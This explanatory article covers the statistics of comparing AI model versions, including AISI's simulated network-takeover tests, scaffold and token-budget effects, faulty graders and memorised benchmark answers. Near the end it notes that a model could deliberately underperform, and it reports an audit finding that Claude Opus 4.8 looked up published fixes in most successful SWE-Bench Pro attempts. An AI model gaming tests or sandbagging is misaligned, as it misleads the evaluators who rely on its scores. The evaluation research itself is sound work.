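The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which covers AISI's results from May.

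The success rate doubled, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether the two checkpoints worked under the same conditions, most importantly the same computing budget. In April each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that performance was still rising at that limit. A larger budget in May could have produced some of the extra completions. The calculations below assume that the budget, tools and simulation were the same.

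Fisher's exact test starts from the nine successes in the 20 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally good, those nine would be scattered among the attempts at random. There are 167,960 ways to pick nine attempts out of 20, and in 31,060 of them the older checkpoint gets three or fewer, a probability of 0.185. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.37, far above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 of 10, against the older one's 3 of 10, to be significantly better.

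The Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives the older checkpoint a Beta(4, 8) distribution and the newer one a Beta(7, 5). In random pairs of values drawn from the two, the newer checkpoint's is higher about 90 percent of the time, which is the probability that it is better. The 95 percent credible interval for the gain runs from about −13 to +60 points.

The same data give a p-value of 0.37 and a probability of 0.90 that the newer checkpoint is better. The two figures differ partly because Fisher's test counts differences in both directions and partly because it is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues cite an old result that the test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very sceptical priors. Replacing the uniform priors with these has the same effect as removing one failure from the older checkpoint's results and one success from the newer one's. The probability that the newer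 checkpoint is better then drops to 0.815, which is exactly 1 minus the one-sided p-value of 0.185. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, about 40 attempts each would give 80 percent power.

Counting completed steps measures partial progress, which is lost when only full completions are counted. Before Mythos Preview, every model had zero completions, but some got further into the attack than others. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Comparing completions alone, 3 of 10 against 0 of 10, gives a p-value of 0.21.

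The advantage of counting steps depends on how much the attempts varied. With three complete attempts and an average of 22 steps, the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18, so the standard deviation is at least about 7 steps. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied as much, the 6-step lead has a standard error of 3.1 steps, which makes the lead about 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. The steps in an attempt form a cluster, since a model that gets stuck early can't complete the later ones. Treating all 320 steps per model as independent results would wrongly put the lead at almost five standard errors. The same calculation for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints requires the number of steps in every attempt by both.

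A second test of the same skill can also help. AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The older checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older one also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines the two simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07, compared with 0.37 and 0.21 when each simulation is tested separately.

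### Sharing information across questions, models and domains

Hierarchical models combine evidence in a more general way. They describe all the results at once, usually on the log-odds scale, where a success rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 50 percent is 0 on this scale, 73 percent is 1, and 95 percent is 2.9. A simple version is the item response formula behind some shortened benchmarks, with α set to 1:

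log-odds of a right answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The software treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution rather than estimating each one separately. It estimates that distribution from all the models' answers. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model.

NIST fitted mixed models of this type to simulated data and to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). When NIST estimated accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, the mixed models gave nearly the same scores as simple averages, but more precisely. On GPQA-Diamond, the ordinary formula gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

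The added precision depends on the statistical model being what NIST calls "well specified". Models like the one above typically assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and that a question is equally hard for all AI models of the same ability. The second assumption can easily fail for a new version. If a developer trains it heavily on chemistry, it will improve mostly on the chemistry questions, and a single ability term will describe that gain poorly. An interval that relies on a false assumption may be narrow and wrong. NIST says testers can check some of the assumptions against the data, and wants them to disclose which statistical model they used. A simple paired comparison needs fewer assumptions, and it already removes the effect of question difficulty that the two versions share.

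Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a Bayesian framework from AISI, go further and connect whole domains, such as coding and reasoning. Their central idea is partial pooling, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards the average of its group. In the simplest case

pooled estimate = w × domain's own score + (1 − w) × average over domains

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the true spread between domains and SE is the standard error of the domain's own score. Suppose domains average 50 percent with a spread of 10 points, and a model gets 3 of 10 questions right in one of them. Its standard error there is 14.5 points, so w is 0.32 and the pooled estimate is 44 percent. With 30 right out of 100, w rises to 0.83 and the estimate is 33 percent. The less data a domain has, the more it borrows from the others.

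This made little difference on large datasets. Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions and found differences similar to those from ordinary significance tests. Neither analysis matched the two models' answers question by question, so neither had the benefit of pairing.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework especially for tests with fewer than 20 results, where the prior matters much more. In an analysis of a single model, their prior favours a spread between domains below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or 5 points near a score of 50 percent. The model scored 47 percent on coding and 84 percent on reasoning. Thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior, but with ten questions per domain it would have pulled the two estimates almost together. They defend priors as explicit and therefore open to criticism, and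 this one looks too narrow for small tests.

A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four methods on an agent benchmark and found that hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates as the amount of data changed. Their estimate of one effect was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This stability is useful, but a strong prior can also keep an estimate stable when it is wrong.

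It is risky to declare two models equivalent whenever one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that answers 3 of 10 questions correctly has an interval of 11 to 61 percent, and one that answers 80 of 200 correctly has an interval of 33 to 47 percent. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the true gap could easily be 20 percentage points. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance avoids this mistake.

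Agent evaluations may also require a distribution other than the binomial, which assumes independent attempts with one fixed success rate. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial predicts. The Beta-Binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary, fit better in their work and in that of Luettgau and colleagues. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume a binomial distribution, so they can be too narrow when results vary more than it predicts.

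### Ceilings and floors

No interval can reveal a gain when the questions are too easy or too hard to measure it. If a model already answers nearly every question correctly, an improved version has almost no room to score higher. If the questions are far too hard, both versions score zero.

Equal gains in ability produce smaller score changes near 0 and 100 percent. If all questions are equally difficult, an improvement of one unit on the log-odds scale raises a score from 50 to 73 percent, but only from 95 to 98 percent or from 1 to 3 percent. The standard error also shrinks near the limits, but more slowly than the gain, so a small improvement in ability takes more questions to detect. The number needed is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. A test on which models score 98 percent therefore needs about 13 times as many questions as one on which they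 score 50 percent.

AISI's results have both problems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that every model scored zero on "Cooling Tower" until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it. Models may have improved a great deal while their scores stayed at zero. If the seven steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 50 percent chance of passing each step would complete the whole attack less than 1 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step it would complete 8 percent of attempts, and ten attempts would still all fail about 42 percent of the time. At 84 percent per step it would complete 30 percent. Steady progress on the steps would look like no progress, followed by a sudden jump. AISI warned in April that the zero didn't necessarily mean the older checkpoint was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary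 IT part of the simulation.

Near 100 percent, AISI expects simulations without defenders to become so easy that they no longer separate the best models or show trends, and it plans to add active monitoring and incident response. If a future version finished "The Last Ones" in all ten attempts, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its success rate would be only 74 percent, yet no later version could score higher. The research organisation METR has a similar problem because it has too few long tasks. Faulty questions can also keep a benchmark's highest achievable score well below 100 percent.

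A model can score near the middle of the scale even if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Luettgau and colleagues examined ten attempts per task on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants that use tools, and found that on most tasks, models either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. A task that both versions always pass, or always fail, can't reveal a difference between them. Testers can find such tasks by checking the success rate on each task, and then add tasks of intermediate difficulty or give credit for partial progress.

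## How prompts, tools, compute budget and hardware change the measured gain

More questions and more runs make a comparison more precise, but they can't correct for a difference in setup. If only version 2 had access to a command line, even a very large test would measure the combined effect of the new model and the command line, without showing how much each contributed.

Setups change between versions because testers keep looking for better ones. Engineers call this search elicitation, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques, none of which changes the model itself. Testers prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, place it in a scaffold, have it write several answers and pick the best, or let several copies of it criticise one another's work.

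Changes to prompts and tools can improve results as much as a large increase in training compute. In a 2023 survey of improvements that need no expensive retraining, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as each one. AISI cites research that puts the equivalent increase at five to twenty times. Estimates from 2023 may not hold for current models, which developers already train to use tools and to reason at length.

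A score measures a model together with its setup. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model working together. A published gain is the difference between the scores of two such combinations, and the setup may have changed along with the model.

### Two versions in two setups

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setup, a tester can run both versions in both setups. Suppose the scores are these:

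| | Old setup | New setup | Effect of the new setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| New version | 46% | 62% | 16 points |
| Gain | 6 points | 12 points | |

An announcement that sets the new version in the new setup against the old version in the old setup would report a headline gain of 22 points. The like-for-like gain, with the same setup for both versions, is 6 points in the old setup and 12 in the new one. The difference between those two gains is the interaction, also 6 points here. It measures how much more the new setup helps the new version than the old one (16 − 10 gives the same answer). Together,

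headline gain = gain in the old setup + effect of the new setup on the old version + interaction

22 = 6 + 10 + 6

The interaction appears only when both the model and the setup change, so it can't be attributed to either alone. A tester who wants just two numbers can average the two model gains (9 points) and, separately, the two setup effects (13 points). These averages also add up to 22, but they divide the interaction equally between model and setup, which is only a convention.

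Each figure answers a different question:

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| How much better is the whole new product than the whole old one? | 22 points |
| What does a company gain by changing the model and leaving its own software alone? | 6 points |
| How much better is the new version in the new setup? | 12 points |
| How much can the old version still improve without further training? | 10 points |
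| How much more does the new setup help the new version? | 6 points |

The 10 points matter for safety. If a regulator approved the old version based on its 40 percent score, users can now get 50 percent from that same version with the new setup, without retraining it.

The interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two. If the scores were independent and equally noisy, the interaction's standard error would be √2 times that of a gain, so detecting it would take twice as many questions as detecting a gain of the same size. Matching by question helps here too, using the difference between the two gains on each question. With 200 questions like those in the earlier example and one run each, the standard error would be about 4.5 points if the gains in the two setups were unrelated, so an interaction of 6 points would not be significant.

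Interactions can also be negative. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and its further-trained version, DeepSWE-preview, on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds. At the recommended temperatures, the gain was 15.0 points in the minimal scaffold and 10.5 in the richer one, an interaction of −4.5 points. The richer scaffold added 7.5 points to the original model's score but only 3.0 to the further-trained model's. Perhaps the extra training had already taught the model some of what the scaffold supplied.

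### Prompts, interfaces and scaffolds

On simple multiple-choice tests, prompt wording now seems to matter little. Popular evaluation programs give different instructions with the same GPQA-Diamond questions. Some ask the model to think step by step, while others only specify the answer format. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions, these differences were not significant, and scores varied about as much when the prompt and temperature stayed the same. That noise could easily hide a true effect of two or three points.

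A model's score can also depend on the API, the interface that testers usually use to let their software run a model on someone else's servers. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points in scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard one that many companies support.

Faults at companies that host open models also affect scores. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off early or returned empty ones. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving the new model GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. A comparison made in the week of a release can therefore understate the gain, because the software serving the new version still has faults that engineers have already fixed for the old one.

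Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of the benchmark's setup. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

METR (2026) found no such effect when it compared its own general scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial scaffolds that each company had optimised for its own models. METR measured how long a task each pairing of model and scaffold could complete. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7 percent of bootstrap samples, so neither had a clear advantage. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result.

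One likely reason is that developers built the commercial products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. The two findings are compatible if a poor scaffold can lower a model's score a lot while several good ones produce similar scores. But METR found only that the differences were not significant, which doesn't show that the scaffolds are equivalent. Its preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in the simple scaffold and GPT-5 in the elaborate one. If so, the choice of scaffold would change the measured gap between the two models.

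### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, a change of scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

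The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each developer designed for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations (compaction).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

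| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points. In the Provider Adapter harness, all six scores lie within 3.2 points of one another, so the effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the scaffold. A ceiling effect accounts for part of this difference. Small differences in the table mean little because ARC Prize uses a single run. Noise from that single run may also explain why the model did worse with low effort than with none.

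GPT-6 Astra scored 54.9 points higher than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both ran in the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9 percent and called the benchmark saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread alongside Sol's 7.8 percent. Subtracting one from the other gives a gain of 92.1 points, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

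ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same information through the same interface and must select which information to keep. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built, and now reports both scores.

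OpenAI objects that an identical interface can be a poor fit for some models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, attributes Sol's low scores to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which its products preserve. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result and ran the test itself, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's results for Astra support it.

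The two-by-two table for Sol and Astra is missing only Sol's score in the Provider Adapter harness on the semi-private games that ARC Prize used for Astra. The 38.3 percent score can't be used because it comes from different games. Without the missing score, we can't tell how much of the 37.2-point difference between Astra's two results Sol would also have gained from the change of harness. OpenAI's experiment suggests that Sol would have gained substantially.

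### Token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can process and write before the tester stops the attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with budgets well above the usual ones. All six ran in the same scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the history grew too long and let the model submit an answer more than once. The table gives the average rise in score from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget.

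| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Rise in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
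| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The coding benchmarks show little effect partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising a lower starting budget of 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the coding tasks by about 25 percent. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

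A larger token budget also changes the measured gain, because newer models usually benefit more from it. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete with an 80 percent success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the improvement trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

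AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones only the newer version could have solved. No model finished the simulated network takeover "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, no version would have finished it, so the measured gain in completions between any two versions would have been zero.

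Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set.

Evaluations with larger token budgets are expensive but affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the average attempt cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running 70 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,500 per version. About 8 percent of the paper's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so further improvements become steadily more expensive.

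McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing versions over a wide range of matched budgets instead of at a single one. Separate runs for each budget aren't necessary. The tester runs every attempt with the largest budget, records how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and calculates

score at budget t = share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens

Subtracting the old version's curve of score against token budget from the new version's gives the gain at each budget. Estimating the scores at small budgets by cutting off longer runs can understate them if the model knows its limit, since a model with few tokens left might submit an answer sooner. Versions can also differ in cost at the same token budget because models differ in their price per token, so a buyer may prefer to compare them at the same cost per task.

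To judge whether the largest budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling:

remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below 1 point counts as weak. This test is very sensitive. With 100 tasks and five attempts each, two late successes out of 500 attempts are enough to exceed the limit, and with 12 FrontierMath problems, one is enough. If a curve still seems to be rising by this measure, the reason may therefore be just one or two lucky attempts.

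### Repeated submissions

The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. In the same experiments, allowing repeated submissions within an attempt raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. If one version could submit only once and the other repeatedly, this difference alone could produce a larger gain than many new releases do.

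On some benchmarks, repeated submissions raise scores more when the model gets feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points when the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A user whose question has no known answer can't tell the model whether it is right.

The scoring rule also matters. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, which resembles pass@k. On most benchmarks, scores were lower when they counted only the first or only the last submission. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A fair comparison has to give both versions the same number of submissions, the same feedback and the same rule for which answer counts.

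### Hardware limits

The memory and processing power of the computer an agent works on can decide whether it succeeds. In February 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which specifies recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

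| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher, significant |

Under the strict limit, the system stopped any task that exceeded its allowance, even for an instant. The main effect of adding capacity, up to about three times the recommended resources, was to prevent these crashes. The score hardly changed because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

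Above that level, the extra resources helped the model solve more tasks. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The model could now install large software packages, start expensive processes and run tests that need a lot of memory.

Hardware limits can favour one version over another if the versions approach a task differently. One task in the benchmark involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing large, standard data-science packages, and run out of memory under a tight limit before writing any of the solution. Others write the calculations themselves and stay within the limit. If a new version installed these packages and the old one didn't, a tight memory limit would reduce the measured gain, but a generous one wouldn't. Anthropic found that more resources helped several of its models, but by different amounts.

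The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of resources and setting a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The distance between the two should be large enough to prevent accidental crashes but small enough that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the limit differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched.

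Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they haven't measured this effect. Alternating the two versions within the same hours would keep the time of day from favouring either one.

### Identical setups or the best setup for each version

Even when both versions are tested with the same setup, the tester has to choose which setup to use. A prompt and scaffold that engineers refined around the old version may suit the new one badly. In the two-by-two example, the measured gain is 6 points with the old setup and 12 with the new one. Astra's results in the Standard harness suggest that a shared minimal setup can also hide much of what a new model can do.

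The alternative is to give each version its best setup. This is fairer to a model that works differently from its predecessor, and it is the right way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, since capable users will look for good setups too. But the "best" setup is only the best anyone has found. If nobody had tried the new setup on the old version, the old version's best known score would still be 40 percent, and the measured gain would be 22 points instead of 12, with the extra 10 points due to tuning.

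Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and leading commercial products to find the limits of what is possible. That is sensible for a leaderboard with dozens of models. A developer comparing just two versions can measure the gain with both setups, and the difference between the two gains shows how much the conclusion depends on the setup.

Comparing the best setups of two versions is fairer when both get the same number of candidate setups, the same engineering time and the same amount of compute for trials. The old version may still have an advantage, because months of earlier work have gone into its prompts. Testers can reduce this advantage by starting both versions from the same plain scaffold, or by letting each version try every setup the other one used. If scores are still rising when the tuning budget runs out, the measured gain could change with more tuning,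 as it can with a larger token budget.

Testers also need separate questions for tuning. If they choose a setup on the same questions they use for the final score, the winner's score includes some luck. One solution is to try every candidate setup on 50 tuning questions, keep the best one for each version, and then run both versions on 200 new questions. If two setups differ by 5 points and the noise is like that in the 200-question example, running each once on the 50 questions would identify the better one only about 78 percent of the time. A wrong choice slightly lowers that version's final score but can't inflate it.

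The tuning questions should also differ enough from the test questions to expose a setup that works only on familiar tasks. The Decoder reports an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3: with a hand-crafted scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the scaffold's designers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

Even after careful tuning, some attempts fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) divide failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a program cutting off the instructions or a model refusing a harmless request, have an easy fix that works on almost any task, so testers should repair them even during the final test. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Testers can try to reduce these on the tuning questions but must count any that occur in the final test. The third kind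 involves trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes. Testers may treat these failures as either spurious or real.

METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not tested in a full evaluation. They are meant for measuring one model's capabilities, so testers comparing two versions also need to look equally hard for spurious failures in both. If they repaired four failed attempts out of 200 for the new version and never examined the old version's failures, they could add 2 percentage points to the measured gain. Even in a well-chosen setup, a model could keep its score low by deliberately underperforming.

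## Faulty tasks, unreliable graders and selective reporting

Coding benchmarks run automated tests on the model's code, mathematics benchmarks compare the answer with a key, and many other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. All three methods mark some answers incorrectly. Adding questions of the same kind doesn't average out these errors, because answers to the new questions are mismarked at a similar rate.

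Suppose a grader accepts a share s of correct work and a share f of wrong work. A version with a true success rate of p then gets

observed score = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A perfect grader would have an s of 1 and an f of 0. If s and f are the same for both versions, subtracting one score from the other gives

observed gain = (s − f) × true gain

With s at 0.95 and f at 0.10, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5. The scores themselves can still be close to the true success rates. A version that succeeds 60 percent of the time scores 61, and one that succeeds 70 percent of the time scores 69.5. An unpaired comparison needs about 38 percent more questions to detect the smaller gain as reliably (1/0.85² is 1.38).

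Grader error does more damage when its rate differs between the two versions. Suppose both versions are right half the time, but f rises to 0.20 for the new version only, perhaps because its wrong answers sound more convincing. The old version then scores 52.5 percent and the new one 57.5 percent. The 5-point gain is entirely grader error, and a larger test would make it look more certain without removing the error.

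### Audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code with tests taken from the programmers' original fix to the software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one problem's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution without it fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

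The 59.4 percent figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. A flaw can make a correct solution fail, so flawed problems are more common in this group than in the benchmark as a whole. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. The audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Their tests evidently accept some solutions, but they may also accept incomplete ones, and auditing a model's failures is a poor way to find that fault.

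The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and slow progress near 80 percent would be weak evidence about the models' abilities. But models do pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the fixes were in the model's training data. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. Strict tests may therefore have hidden some real progress while memorised fixes inflated scores, and the published scores are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

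OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well. An automated filter checked every task and flagged 286 for closer review. Among those, AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the public set), and human engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI's estimate that about 30 percent of tasks are broken applies to the whole public set because the filter covered every task. The estimate could be too low, since nobody reviewed the tasks the filter did not flag.

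The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the broken tasks rejected all good work, no model could honestly score above about 70 percent, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of them. Some have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, the problem engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. A model may also guess an unstated requirement or already know it. Even a change from fail to pass on every broken task would explain only 30 of the 57 points gained. The broken tasks matter much more when comparing two models that both score around 80 percent, because they could easily account for a gap of a few points.

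FrontierMath shows that a benchmark's makers can greatly underestimate its errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and assumed a rate of 10 percent to be cautious. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had since flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected edition, which came out in June and addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

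A wrong answer key lowers the scores only of models that can solve the problem, so it tends to hide the progress of the best models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections to the benchmark's hardest tier in January 2026. One fixed a grader error, and regrading stored answers gave credit only to GPT-5 Pro and several configurations of GPT-5.2. The other fixed an error in a problem statement, which required Epoch to rerun the stronger models, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. On a private set of 48 problems, the two corrections added about 4 percentage points to GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over any model that solved neither.

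The June corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings broadly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post and so a weak source. If that is right, comparing an old version's score on the first edition with a new version's score on the corrected one would count the effect of the corrections as a capability gain, so both versions should be scored on the same edition.

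### Answers memorised in training

The public text used to train language models can include benchmark questions and their answers. To check for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every SWE-bench Verified problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for some problems. This shows that the models had been trained on part of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores.

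If a version has memorised the answers to 10 percent of a benchmark's questions and would otherwise solve 60 percent of those, memorisation adds 4 percentage points to its score. This has little effect on the measured gain if the old version memorised the same answers. But a newer version is usually trained on more recent text, which is likely to contain more copies and discussions of an old benchmark, so memorisation will tend to raise its score more.

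A model can also pass a faulty test by using a memorised answer. One problem from the Django web toolkit requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally able model without that knowledge could write a good solution and fail.

Private or newly written questions are the obvious protection against memorisation. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases of it on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished, but Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

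### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access may be able to look up answers it hasn't memorized. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor concluded that the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

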